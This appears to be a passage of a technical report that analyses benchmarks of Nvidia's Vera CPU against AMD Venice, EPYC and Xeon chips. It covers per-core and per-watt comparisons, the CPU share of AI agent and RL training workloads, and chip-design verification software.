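However, many of the programs probably left cores idle. HotHardware reports that a single Vera matched or beat x86 machines with two processors. A second processor nearly doubles the speed of a program that can use every core, so a single Vera would be unlikely to keep up if most of the tests were programs of that kind. If a program uses the same small number of cores on both chips, the lead per processor is also the lead per core. The true per-core figure for the 9575F is therefore somewhere between 0.80 and 1.10, and the average doesn't show which company has the faster core.

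Phoronix also divided some individual results by the number of cores. This calculation favors chips with fewer cores whenever part of a program can't run in parallel. Suppose 2% of a build has to run on a single core. By Amdahl's law, 64 cores finish the build 28 times as fast as one core, and 128 identical cores finish it 36 times as fast. Dividing by the number of cores gives 0.44 and 0.28, so the cores of the 128-core chip look 36% slower even though they are the same.

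Nvidia points out that Vera compiled the Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest time Phoronix had measured in that test, and was twice as fast per core as a 128-core processor. The per-core advantage is weaker than it sounds because some of it comes from the difference in core counts.

The same effect makes Vera's wins over the 64-core 9575F more convincing, because Vera has more cores. Vera had the best result per core in the kernel build. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* reports that Vera was almost 20% better per core than any x86 chip in 7-Zip, a compression program. The 9575F was ahead per core when compiling Gem5, a program that simulates processors.

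The average, a geometric mean, also depends heavily on a few programs. Tom's Hardware notes that Vera didn't win most of the tests outright, and that its lead came partly from very strong results on LuaJIT, the ClickHouse database and a set of Java programs called Renaissance. A chip that is 2% slower on eight tests and 70% faster on two others would still be 9% faster by geometric mean.

The choice of tests therefore matters a lot, and Nvidia limited the tests to the chip's "intended markets and target use-cases". Larabel already used these benchmarks on other servers, but called them a small subset of what he would normally run. Nvidia also didn't let him monitor power or clock rate, so the May results don't include performance per watt.

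### AMD's rack comparison

AMD responded on 10 June, claiming that a rack of servers with its 256-core Venice chips would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Vera servers. Roach (2026), in *AMD fires back at Nvidia*, advised readers to "mind the footnotes".

The footnotes matter because AMD had not tested Vera. In AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), the company explains how it made the comparison:

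1. AMD took its own results for a server with two Grace chips, from AMD's 2024 comparison of Grace with an older EPYC generation.
2. It multiplied them by 1.63, the average gain from Grace to Vera in Phoronix's May test.
3. It estimated Venice's performance at about 1.7 times that of the EPYC 9965, its current 192-core chip.
4. It estimated the power of each two-processor server from the processors' rated power and assumptions about the other parts.
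5. It worked out how many servers could share 100 kilowatts, and multiplied that number by the performance of one server.

The table gives AMD's results relative to Vera. Dividing a rack figure by the relative number of servers per rack gives the lead AMD assumed for a single server.

| | EPYC 9965 | 256-core Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Servers per rack | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| SPECrate 2017 Integer, per rack | 1.60 | 2.40 |
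| SPECrate 2017 Integer, per server | 1.88 | 3.38 |
| Mean of six workloads, per rack | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Mean of six workloads, per server | 2.79 | 4.65 |

AMD used the same factor of 1.63 for all six workloads, which also included Java, web serving, two in-memory data stores and a relational database. But Moore and colleagues at the University of Bristol later found that the gain from Grace to Vera varies widely, from 1.43 times on a materials science program to 2.76 times on a fluid simulation.

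The factor is probably too low for busy servers, because it comes from tests that often left cores idle. AMD's workloads are meant to fill a server, and Vera then benefits more from having 22% more cores than Grace and a second thread on each. Nvidia claims that Vera has twice the performance of Grace. If that held for these workloads, AMD's lead per rack would fall from 3.3 to 2.7 times for Venice, and from 2.37 to 1.9 times for the 9965.

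AMD's per-core figures also don't fit its rack figures. In the same document, AMD estimated that a 96-core Venice would be 11% faster per core than Vera, and a 64-core model 27% faster. But if a server with the 256-core Venice has 2.9 times as many cores as a Vera server and is 3.38 times as fast, each of its cores is about 16% faster than Vera's. The 256-core chip has less power per core than the 96-core one, so its cores should be slower. AMD doesn't explain the difference.

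Since every rack gets 100 kilowatts, the rack figures are claims about performance per watt, but AMD didn't measure these servers' power use either. AMD fairly describes the estimates as a "directional comparison rather than direct measured rack benchmarks", but a headline figure of 3.3 times is more precise than the method allows.

### Venice's own scores

AMD soon had better evidence. On 23 July, two days after Nvidia published its white paper, Mujtaba's *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera* (2026) reported that AMD had launched Venice and claimed it had 2.2 times Vera's throughput and 20% higher single-core performance. AMD published more detail in a white paper in September. Its main result, according to TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026), is that the 256-core EPYC 9996 scored 2.24 times as high as Vera in SPECrate 2026.

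AMD almost certainly took Vera's score from Nvidia instead of testing the chip. Nvidia had published 925 for a server with two Veras, and in August it used 2,070 as the score for Venice. Dividing 2,070 by 925 gives 2.24 after rounding.

It was reasonable for AMD to borrow Nvidia's score, because Nvidia had no reason to understate its own chip's performance and both companies used the GCC 15.2 compiler. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* points out that other comparisons in the white paper mix different major versions of GCC, which can change the results substantially. It adds that AMD didn't specify how many copies of each program it ran.

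In June, AMD's method gave a Venice server 3.38 times Vera's performance on the older SPEC integer suite. In September, the lead was 2.24 times on the new suite. The suites differ, but probably not by enough to explain a drop of a third, so the June estimate looks far too high. With the September score and AMD's own power estimate, a Venice rack would do about 1.6 times as much integer work as a Vera rack (2.24 × 0.71), down from 2.4 times with the June estimate.

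Per core, Vera still leads the 9996 by about 1.3 times, as Nvidia's August figures suggested.

AMD offers a 96-core Venice with a higher clock rate for work that needs fast individual cores. Its lead over Vera is about 20%, but the coverage is unclear on whether that is per core or for the whole chip. Mujtaba and the Tom's Hardware headline describe a per-core lead, while the Tom's Hardware article says the whole chip is 20% faster. A 20% lead per core would make the whole chip about 31% faster, whereas a 20% lead for the whole chip would make each core only 10% faster, close to AMD's June estimate of 11%.

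The 96-core model may also match Vera in memory bandwidth per core, one of Vera's main strengths. AMD (2026) lists 16 memory channels for Venice, with speeds of up to 12,800 million transfers a second. If the 96-core chip supports the fastest memory, its peak bandwidth is 17 GB/s per core, compared with 14 for Vera and 6.4 for the 256-core chip.

### Scientific programs on two-processor servers

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, this time in a two-processor server and with power and clock monitoring. It ran scientific computing programs, including OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and WRF, which forecasts weather. The table uses details from ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026).

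| Two processors | Total cores | Memory | Usual peak clock rate | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 176 | LPDDR5X-9600 | 3.2–3.3 GHz | 842 W |
| EPYC 9755 | 256 | DDR5-6400 | 4.3 GHz | about the same as Vera |
| EPYC 9575F | 128 | DDR5-6400 | 5.0 GHz | slightly more than Vera |
| Xeon 6980P | 256 | MRDIMM-8800 | 3.9 GHz | almost 1,000 W |

Vera had the highest geometric mean of the four, and its largest leads were in programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth. But TweakPC's *NVIDIA* notes that AMD was still ahead in some tests, and that how Vera compared with the EPYCs in OpenFOAM depended on the problem size.

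These are the first public measurements of Vera's performance per watt against its rivals. Vera did the most work on average and used no more power than the others, so it also did the most work per watt. TweakPC reports that Vera led in work per watt in several individual tests.

The power readings call for some caution. The two Veras peaked at 1,044 watts, although their combined limit should be 900 watts. The readings may include Vera's memory or capture short bursts above the limit, and different companies' sensors may cover different parts of the processor. Vera would probably still lead after a correction for memory, because its memory modules use less power than those in the x86 servers.

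The clock rates also provide information missing from Nvidia's documents. Vera's peak clock rate was well below those of all three rivals, so its performance has to come from doing more work per cycle, as Nvidia says. To match a 9575F core running at 5.0 GHz, an Olympus core at 3.25 GHz has to do 1.54 times as much work per cycle. The requirement is lower when all of the AMD chip's cores are busy, because they then run below their peak clock rate.

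### Where Vera wins and loses

In the tests they published in November, Moore and colleagues also ran six scientific applications, comparing Vera's 88 cores with 96 on each of the AMD and Intel chips. They ran each application once per configuration and did not measure power. Nvidia lent them the Vera sample and invited them to its headquarters.

On these applications, Vera was on average 1.89 times as fast as Grace, while the Intel chip was 1.72 times as fast. Vera was therefore 10% faster than the Intel chip per processor and 20% faster per core. Vera's gains over Grace were fairly even, but much of the Intel chip's average gain came from two programs that it ran much faster than Vera did.

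Vera did best on programs that depend on memory bandwidth. OpenFOAM ran 2.2 times as fast on Vera as on Grace, close to the 2.4-fold increase in measured bandwidth. Vera also did well on CP2K, which calculates the forces between atoms, running it 1.68 times as fast as Grace, compared with 1.28 times for Intel and 1.03 times for AMD.

Vera did worst on programs that spend most of their time on arithmetic:

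- **miniBUDE**, which tests how molecules fit together, ran 2.38 times as fast on the AMD chip as on Vera.
- **GROMACS**, which simulates the movement of molecules, ran 1.65 times as fast on the Intel chip.
- **CASTEP**, which calculates the properties of materials, ran 1.64 times as fast on the Intel chip and 1.14 times as fast on AMD's.

Vector width explains the miniBUDE result. AMD's vector instructions handle 512 bits at a time and Vera's handle 128, so each Vera core had to execute almost four times as many instructions. Vera averaged 4.32 instructions per cycle, 1.8 times AMD's figure, but was still much slower. Intel's chip could have done better in this test, because the compiler used 256-bit vectors even though the chip supports wider ones.

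Better software might narrow some of these gaps. Moore and colleagues used the same general-purpose math libraries on every chip, and these weren't yet optimized for Olympus. According to Shilov, Nvidia claims a 39% gain from tuning, but even the full gain would not close the gap with Intel on CASTEP or GROMACS. Intel and AMD also have their own optimized libraries. Moore and colleagues add that many programs of this kind, including GROMACS and CASTEP, can also run on GPUs, which are much faster at arithmetic.

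The AMD chip was also 1.22 times as fast as Vera on a large version of CG, a test that solves systems of equations, although Vera was faster on a smaller version. A processor keeps a short list of recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. On the large problem, the translation Vera needed was missing from its list about 90 times as often as on the AMD chip, so Vera spent much of its time looking up addresses.

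Vera's win on EP, a test of pure arithmetic, means little because the AMD and Intel chips did surprisingly badly on it. They were busy only 61% and 53% of the time, and Moore and colleagues couldn't find out why.

### What the second thread adds

The Bristol tests also measured how much extra work the second thread gets done, which Nvidia's descriptions of Spatial Multithreading left out. The average gain on the scientific applications was 11%. Intel's version of SMT added about 5% on the applications where it helped.

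Results varied widely around the average. Neutral, which simulates the paths of neutrons, ran 1.91 times as fast with two threads per core as with one. A single thread spent most of its time waiting for memory, so a second could use the core during those waits and barely slow the first. EP gained 39% because each of its threads runs a long chain of dependent instructions, and two chains keep more of the core busy than one.

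With two threads per core, a large version of FT, a test based on Fourier transforms, ran at 0.61 times its single-thread speed. The two threads needed more data than their shared L2 cache could hold, so they kept pushing out each other's data. When the researchers made the program work on smaller blocks of data, the second thread sped it up by 13%. Customers therefore have reason to test their own programs before turning on Vera's second threads.

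Moore and colleagues also describe a setting in Vera's firmware that divides a core's vector units only when both threads are running vector instructions. Otherwise, one thread can use all six. The setting may be one of the extra SMT configurations that Righi mentioned to other Linux developers in July.

### Tom's Hardware tests both rivals

Tom's Hardware ran a broader test on its own Vera server and published the results on 30 October in *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*. It compared Vera with chips from Intel's Granite Rapids-AP family, which includes the Xeon 6980P, and AMD's Turin generation, which includes the 9575F and 9755. The tests included SPEC, Python, databases, cryptography, compiling code and rendering images.

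Vera had the best results in Python and "unmatched" memory bandwidth. Both findings support Nvidia on important points, since Python was one of the four programs behind its SPEC claims. The reviewer doubted that Nvidia had designed the chip for a change in demand that began only six months earlier, but concluded that the company's claims "aren't full of hot air".

On 10 November, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC 'Venice' deep dive and benchmarking* reported that the EPYC 9686F outperformed Vera. The 9686F is one of AMD's F models, so it is presumably the 96-core chip behind AMD's claim of a 20% lead. The result matters because AMD's own comparison relied on a score that Nvidia had published, which made Vera's performance the weak part of AMD's estimate. In the same test, two 256-core chips were up to 93% faster than the previous EPYC generation. That is a best case, but it makes AMD's June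 estimate of an average 1.7-fold gain look plausible.

The November article describes Venice's power-management features, but neither article has a benchmark section on power use, so it is still unclear whether Venice or Vera does more work per watt. On SPEC's integer programs, the 256-core Venice does more work per watt if its server uses less than 2.24 times as much power as Vera's. AMD estimates 1.41 times as much, which would put Venice ahead.

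Venice is also the most important comparison for new buyers. In September, Tom's Hardware still described Venice as upcoming, and in late October, Roach reported that Vera had just become generally available in Oracle's cloud.

The table shows which chip leads in each comparison. It lists no measurement where the only available figures are a rival company's estimates. The per-core and per-processor results for Venice combine AMD's scores with Nvidia's score for Vera, and they rest on the assumption that the 96-core model's 20% lead is a lead per core.

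| Vera compared with | Per core | Per processor | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 72 cores | Vera, by 1.3–1.6× | Vera, by 1.6× in general tests and 1.9× in scientific applications | No measurement |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | Vera, by 1.6–2.3× | Vera, by 1.55× | Vera, in scientific programs |
| EPYC 9575F, 64 cores | Unclear, 0.8–1.1× | Vera, by 1.1× | Vera, in scientific programs |
| EPYC 9755, 128 cores | Vera, in scientific programs | Vera, in scientific programs | Vera, in scientific programs |
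| EPYC 9965, 192 cores | No direct measurement | No direct measurement | No measurement |
| Venice, 96 cores | Venice, by about 1.2× | Venice, by about 1.3× | No measurement |
| Venice, 256 cores | Vera, by about 1.3× | Venice, by 2.24× | No measurement |

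## Do AI agents run faster on Vera?

Agents should usually finish somewhat sooner on Vera than on the x86 chip Nvidia compared it with, but the gain will be far smaller than Nvidia's headline figure of 1.8 times. The CPU does only part of an agent's work. If tools take 30% of a task's time and Vera runs all of them 1.8 times as fast, the task finishes about 13% sooner. In published measurements, tools take from about 2% to almost 90% of a task's time.

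### What the CPU does for an agent

Most of the tools that AI agents use run on CPUs. These include the compilers and tests that coding agents run in a sandbox, the browsers that agents use to visit websites, and the databases that agents search to answer questions from documents.

Nvidia gives the example of a model that decides to compile and run a small program called hello.c. One pass through the loop works like this:

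1. The GPU generates the command. The agent's sandbox has almost nothing to do.
2. A CPU picks the command out of the model's text and passes it to the sandbox.
3. The compiler runs in the sandbox, followed by the program itself. The GPU can't continue this agent's task until both finish.
4. A CPU collects the output and prepares it for the model.
5. The GPU processes the result and generates the next step.

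During steps 2 to 4, the GPU has nothing to compute for this agent, but it can process other agents' requests. The training framework in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) overlaps many attempts for this reason.

An agent waiting for a tool to finish can still take up GPU memory, because the system keeps the model's intermediate results for the text so far. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coding session can hold up to 11 GB of this data. Faster tools shorten the time this data sits unused.

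In reinforcement learning, CPUs also score the model's attempts. In *Sandman* (2026), the model gets a bug report and edits the code in a sandbox. When the model stops, the training system applies its changes to a fresh copy of the code in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The test results determine the reward. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), another training system, either fixed rules or a second model can do the scoring. A second model would normally need a GPU, so a faster CPU would help less.

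AI companies run this work at large scale. DeepSeek has used one sandbox service for all such training from its V3.2 model to V4.1, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026).

### The share of time that tools take

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest shares of agent time spent outside the model. They ran five agents on two machines, one with an Intel CPU and a slower GPU, the other with Nvidia's Grace CPU and a faster GPU. An agent that searched 115 GB of documents spent 81–89% of its time on the search. A coding agent spent 25–38% of its time running code on the first machine and up to 65% on the second, where the faster GPU reduced the model's running time.

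The models in these tests had at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models usually take longer to respond, which would lower the CPU's share.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found much smaller CPU shares in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They ran the coding agent Claude Code with two open models on five sets of tasks, and running the model took 71–98% of the time. Souvik Kundu of Intel, which sells server CPUs, is an author of both papers, so a commercial interest in finding large CPU shares doesn't explain the difference.

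*TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) measured an average tool share during training of 43% on command-line tasks but only 7% on database queries. Three other studies measured agents at work: *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), *AgentLens* (2026), which compared software frameworks for agents, and *AgentCgroup* (2026), which covered 144 coding tasks.

The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law. If tools take up a fraction *f* of a task's time and run 1.8 times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction *f* × (1 − 1/1.8), or about 0.44 × *f*.

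| Work | Measured by | Tools' share of time | Time saved at 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Yuan and colleagues | 2–4% | 1–2% |
| Database queries, in training | Kumar and colleagues | 7% | 3% |
| Web search | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 10.5% | 5% |
| Software engineering | Yuan and colleagues | up to 18% | up to 8% |
| Coding | *AgentCgroup* | 13–24% | 6–11% |
| Various agent frameworks | *AgentLens* | 22–43% | 10–19% |
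| Coding | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 39% | 17% |
| Command-line tasks, in training | Kumar and colleagues | 43% | 19% |
| Coding | Raj and colleagues | 25–65% | 11–29% |
| Document search | Raj and colleagues | 81–89% | 36–40% |

These estimates of the savings are probably too high because tool time includes more than local CPU work. Yuan and colleagues counted web requests and calls to secondary agents as tool time, and those agents spend some of that time waiting for a model. The database in Kumar and colleagues' test ran in Google's cloud, so a faster CPU in the training cluster would not have sped up its queries.

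Chang and colleagues found that in five of ten applications, work outside the main model took either most of the time or about as much time as the model. An agent that operated a desktop spent over 70% of its time on such work. An agent that ran machine-learning experiments spent 90%, but its sandboxes also used GPUs.

The CPU's share of energy varies just as widely. On the machine with Grace, Raj and colleagues measured the power each chip used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61% of this extra energy in document search. For the coding agent, it accounted for 10–16% with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128.

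### How much a faster core shortens tool time

Even local tools may not speed up in proportion to the core. For *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues recorded a model's responses on 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor at different settings, so the agent took the same steps each time. They then subtracted the simulated GPU time and compared the remaining time across settings.

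Raising the clock rate 2.2 times, from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, made the median task run 1.15 times as fast with one agent and 1.34 times as fast with eight agents on eight cores. The average task ran about 1.2 times as fast in both cases.

If a fraction *f* of the remaining time depends on the clock rate, an overall gain of 1.2 times means

1 − 1/1.2 = *f* × (1 − 1/2.2)

and *f* is about 0.3. A core that was 1.8 times as fast would then cut this time by about 14%. For a task that spends 30% of its time on tools, the total saving would be only 4%, instead of 13%.

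This is a rough estimate for Vera, whose cores get their speed from doing more work per cycle. The researchers also didn't establish what took up the rest of the time. One possible explanation is waiting for disks or networks, which a faster core wouldn't shorten.

The same experiments support Nvidia's argument that extra cores don't help a single agent. Going from one core to four made the median task at most 5% faster. But doubling the memory speed changed the median by only about 1%, so a single agent would gain little from Vera's memory bandwidth. A server with 88 busy cores uses memory far more heavily than this test did.

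### Nvidia's 1.8× for training

Nvidia claims in its white paper, whose text is on GamesBeat, that Vera "drives 1.8x for RL training". The text doesn't name the model, the training task or the machine Vera was compared with, and the appendix covers only the SPEC benchmarks. Cozma and Lam complain that Nvidia presented "an unlabeled pictogram" as a result.

A CPU that is 1.8 times as fast can't make training 1.8 times as fast, because GPUs do much of the work. *VenusRL* (2026) reports that the model's attempts take over 70% of training time. If tools take 43% of the attempts' time, as in the command-line tasks, they account for roughly 30% of training time (0.7 × 0.43). The faster CPU would then make training 1.15 times as fast. Nvidia's figure probably describes only the CPU's part.

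The gain could be even smaller in systems that keep updating the model while other attempts are running. *Sandman* notes that this can hide sandbox delays, although a slow attempt still takes up a slot that another could use.

Nvidia has used the figure 1.8 for several different things. At the Computex trade show it claimed 1.8 times faster "task completion", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia touts adoption for Vera CPU from world’s tech leaders* (2026). Nvidia's post about the hello.c example gives 1.8 times as the gain in sandbox performance, with a footnote that mentions only "measured data" and the latest x86 chip. The white paper gives it as Vera's best per-core lead on SPEC, but Nvidia ran those tests in July, after Computex, so they can't be the source of the Computex claim.

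### 22,500 environments in a rack

Nvidia advertises that a Vera CPU Rack supports "more than 22,500" environments at once, which is simply one for each of its 22,528 cores.

Dedicated cores have an advantage over shared ones. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test by Chang's group in which eight coding sandboxes ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had 16 of its own.

But most sandboxes don't keep a core busy. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* reports average CPU use of 22% for coding and 14% for web search, because the agents spent much of their time waiting for responses. An operator can therefore put several sandboxes on each core and accept some delay when too many are active at once.

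Memory is a harder limit. *VenusRL* reports that memory determines how many sandboxes fit on a production server, because the system can't create another once it has allocated all the memory. Nvidia recommends 200 TB for the rack, or about 9 GB per core. That would fit 50,000 sandboxes if each reserved 4 GB, but only 12,500 if each reserved 16 GB.

It is difficult to choose how much memory to reserve for each sandbox. Chang and colleagues found that the median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 GB, while one reached 28 GB during compilation and tests. In the *VenusRL* system, sandboxes used only about 8% of a server's memory on average.

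### What customers measured

The customer test closest to an agent's work comes from Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Nvidia, Perplexity copied a code repository and ran the repository's tests in sandboxes, and Vera finished about 1.5 times as fast as an x86 processor. Vera also started groups of sandboxes up to 1.9 times as fast. Nvidia doesn't name the x86 chip or say how many cores either machine used, and its description of the job doesn't include time for the model to run.

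Faster starts could matter more than faster tools for short tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, preparing the sandbox and the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Suppose a task spends 42% of its time on the model, 38% on preparation and 20% on tools. With Perplexity's results, the new total would be

42 + 38/1.9 + 20/1.5 ≈ 75

so the task would finish 25% sooner. Operators can also avoid much of the preparation through software. Rufus-Air, for example, restores saved sandboxes in seconds instead of starting new ones.

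Two data companies reported larger gains over x86 chips that Nvidia again doesn't name. Starburst measured 3 times the speed on large database queries, and Redpanda measured up to 6 times lower latency on streams of live data.

A server with 1.5 times the capacity can have 6 times lower latency, so Redpanda's result doesn't mean that Vera is 6 times as fast. In a simple model of a queue, the average time per request is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), with both measured in requests per second. If 90 requests arrive each second, a server that can handle 100 takes an average of a tenth of a second per request, and one that can handle 150 takes a sixtieth. Nvidia doesn't say how heavily loaded the servers were.

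### Who has deployed Vera

Nvidia's lists of adopters mix firms that use Vera with firms that are only considering it. The table separates them, using the Computex announcement and Nvidia's later statements. Oracle's placement is based on Roach's report in late October that customers could rent Vera servers in Oracle's cloud.

| Status | Firms |
|---|---|
| In service for customers | Oracle |
| Received early systems | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI |
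| Planned to deploy, as of Computex | Akamai, ByteDance, Cloudflare, CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, Redpanda, Starburst, Together AI, Vultr |
| Tested it and was "looking to deploy" | Perplexity |
| Planned to expand capacity with it | New York Stock Exchange |

Some of the firms that planned to deploy Vera may have started using it since Computex. Nvidia's announcement at the time was imprecise, listing ByteDance and CoreWeave both among customers "exploring" the chip and among those planning to deploy it.

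Nvidia said such CPUs moved "from announcement to production" when it delivered the first systems to AI companies, though receiving a system is a much smaller step than running a service on it. At the time of Computex, Anthropic was still evaluating Vera, and its head of compute, James Bradbury, called the CPU "a promising part of the ecosystem".

Nvidia said at Computex that Vera was in full production and that the company had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace CPUs. GamesBeat's report of the announcement gives no shipment or sales figure for Vera. Sales of standalone Vera servers would be a better sign than total shipments of whether customers choose Vera over x86, because every Vera Rubin NVL72 rack includes 36 Vera chips.

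### The case for more, cheaper cores

An operator running thousands of agents may care more about how many tasks finish per hour than about how long each one takes. AMD's 256-core Venice suits this goal because its total SPEC score is 2.24 times Vera's, although Vera's individual cores are faster.

If a training system has 150 equal tests to run, each on one core, a Vera server can start them all at once and could finish up to 1.3 times as fast as a Venice server. Its lead would probably be smaller in practice, because most of the Venice server's 512 cores would be idle and the others could run at a higher clock rate. With 10,000 tests, the Venice server would finish in less than half the Vera server's time.

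Sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs over three months in the *VenusRL* system, so cheaper cores could save a lot of money. Software can also reduce the work. Kumar and colleagues reused the results of repeated tool calls and cut the median time per call by up to 6.9 times, far more than any new CPU could. Reusing results works well in training, where many attempts at one task repeat the same steps, but less well for agents that each do something different.

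The argument for faster cores is stronger when a training step must wait for its slowest attempt. In Kumar and colleagues' command-line tasks, the most extreme 1% of attempts spent over 92% of their time on tools. Extra cores wouldn't shorten an attempt that was running one long program.

GPUs also cost so much that a small gain in their output can justify an expensive CPU. If CPUs make up a tenth of a system's cost and faster CPUs raise the system's output by 5%, the operator can pay up to 50% more for them and still break even. But the fastest cores may not be Nvidia's, as AMD claims its 96-core Venice leads Vera by about 20%.

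Tom's Hardware pointed out in October that no standard benchmark measures CPUs on complete agent tasks. Adiletta and colleagues have published their recordings and software, which could serve as a starting point. Replaying the same tasks on Vera and an EPYC, first with one agent and then with every core busy, would show how much time one chip saves over the other.

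## What chip-design work does Nvidia run on Vera, and what does 1.5× mean?

Nvidia's engineers also need fast CPUs, because much of the software that checks a chip design doesn't suit GPUs. In July, Nvidia said that two such programs ran up to 1.5 times as fast on Vera, but it didn't name the processor it compared Vera with. At best, a nine-hour run would take six hours.

### From a written description to a layout

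Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a layout:

1. Architects decide how the main parts of the chip will work, such as the number of cores and the size of the caches.
2. Engineers write a register-transfer level (RTL) description. It lists the values that the chip stores and the rules for updating them in each clock cycle.
3. A synthesis program converts the RTL into logic gates and the connections between them.
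4. A place-and-route program gives each gate a position and draws the wires.
5. Other programs check the timing, the power use and the factory's manufacturing rules. The company then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tapeout.

Verification starts with the first RTL and continues until tapeout. Most of it happens at step 2, because a mistake in the RTL carries through to every later step. Cadence's Jasper and Synopsys's VCS, the two programs in Nvidia's announcement, are both used mostly at that step.

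### Simulating a circuit

Suppose two parts of a chip, A and B, share a connection to memory. A small circuit called an arbiter decides which of them can use it in each cycle, and it must never grant both requests. The arbiter stores one value, whose turn it is, and follows three rules:

- Grant A's request if it is A's turn or B isn't asking.
- Grant B's request if it is B's turn or A isn't asking.
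- If both ask in the same cycle, switch the turn for the next cycle.

A logic simulator such as VCS feeds requests into a model of the circuit and works out the result cycle by cycle:

| Cycle | A asks | B asks | Turn | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | A | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | A | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | B | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | A | no | yes |

The simulator tracks events, which are changes in a signal, so it can skip any part of the chip where nothing changed. Between cycles 2 and 3, the turn passes from A to B, and the simulator recalculates the two grants. Both have changed, so it then recalculates everything that depends on them.

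Suppose an engineer forgets the condition in the second rule, so the arbiter grants every request from B. In cycle 2 it would grant both requests, and an automatic check would report the error. But a test in which A and B never send requests in the same cycle would miss it. If each sends requests at random in 1% of cycles, both send one in the same cycle only once in 10,000 cycles on average.

Many real bugs appear only in a much rarer coincidence, so companies simulate enormous numbers of random cases. They also rerun their tests whenever the design changes, which is called regression testing. In a Computex announcement carried by I-Connect007, Cadence said thousands of Nvidia engineers use billions of compute hours a year to run millions of tests. If a compute hour means one core for one hour, two billion of them would occupy about 228,000 cores all year, roughly the number in ten Vera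 CPU Racks.

### Proving that a bug can't happen

Formal verification can rule out a bug, which simulation can do only if it covers every case. An engineer states a property, such as "the arbiter never grants A and B in the same cycle", and a program such as Jasper searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks it.

The correct arbiter could grant both requests only if it received them at the same time. The first rule would then require it to be A's turn, and the second would require it to be B's. It can't be both turns at once, so the property holds for every possible sequence of requests. For the faulty arbiter, the program would return a counterexample in which A and B both make requests on A's turn.

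A person can check the arbiter by hand because its two requests and one stored turn have only eight combinations. Each additional bit doubles the number, and 100 bits have about 10³⁰ combinations. The program therefore uses a solver to avoid checking them one by one. The solver picks a value for one signal, works out what follows, and continues with other signals until it finds a violation or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it records which choices caused it, so that it won't repeat that combination, and tries another value.

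The program also has to work out which states the chip can reach, because a violation in a state it can't reach is not a bug. The program can run out of time or memory on a large design, so engineers tend to use formal verification on small, critical blocks such as arbiters, and simulation on whole chips.

### Why these programs need fast cores and memory

A simulator can't calculate cycle 4 of the arbiter until it has worked out whose turn it is after cycle 3. It can divide a large chip among several cores, but the cores have to exchange signals constantly, and waiting for those signals can cancel much of the gain. A solver's work is also hard to divide because each guess depends on the results of earlier ones. Extra cores are easier to use for separate tests, or for separate properties of the same design.

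Both kinds of program also access memory irregularly. The state of a large chip can take gigabytes, and the simulator jumps between distant parts of it as signals change. A solver repeatedly searches a growing list of recorded conflicts. A simulator that compiles a large design also produces a very large program, so the core must constantly fetch new instructions, which should suit Olympus's wide decoder.

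Nvidia says Vera offers "consistent low latency" for this work, but University of Bristol researchers measured high memory latency, which could slow a single large simulation on an otherwise idle machine. A server running many simulations at once is more likely to benefit from Vera's bandwidth.

### Where GPUs and emulators help

Logic simulation is a poor fit for GPUs because only a small share of the signals may change in a given cycle, and each change can trigger different logic.

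The physical side of chip design suits GPUs much better, because programs that simulate heat, electric fields or light solve huge systems of equations. SiliconANGLE reported that Keysight, which makes design and test software, sped up electromagnetic simulations by up to 10 times with one of Nvidia's GPU libraries. Silvaco, another software company, simulated an optical component with 3.2 billion mesh points in under four hours on 32 GPUs. Cadence reported a 15-fold gain in verification with a GPU-based tool for circuit boards and chip packaging. That is ten times Vera's 1.5× figure, but for a different kind of work.

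Engineers use hardware emulators when a simulation would take too long. An emulator is a large machine whose circuits can mimic the new chip. Suppose starting an operating system takes 10 billion cycles. A simulator that runs 1,000 cycles a second would need about four months, while an emulator that runs a million cycles a second would finish in under three hours.

Synopsys sells ZeBu emulators for testing whole systems and their power use before manufacturing, and HAPS prototyping machines for developing software (Synopsys, 2026). Loading a new design into one of these machines takes time, and engineers can see every signal more easily in a simulator, so they still do much of their daily debugging on CPUs. This is the part of the work that Vera can speed up.

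### What Nvidia announced

Nvidia said it is deploying Vera "throughout the EDA workflows" for its future processors, including Vera's successor, Rosa. Its post includes a photo captioned "Vera cluster in NVIDIA Portland data center" but doesn't give the number of chips, so the cluster could be handling a large share of Nvidia's verification or only a few trial projects.

Nvidia's performance figures cover only part of its Vera deployment. Nvidia says its early tests included "several leading EDA applications", but it reports results for only two, Jasper and VCS, and only on selected workloads. It gives no results for synthesis or place-and-route, although it lists implementation among the tasks that need good CPUs.

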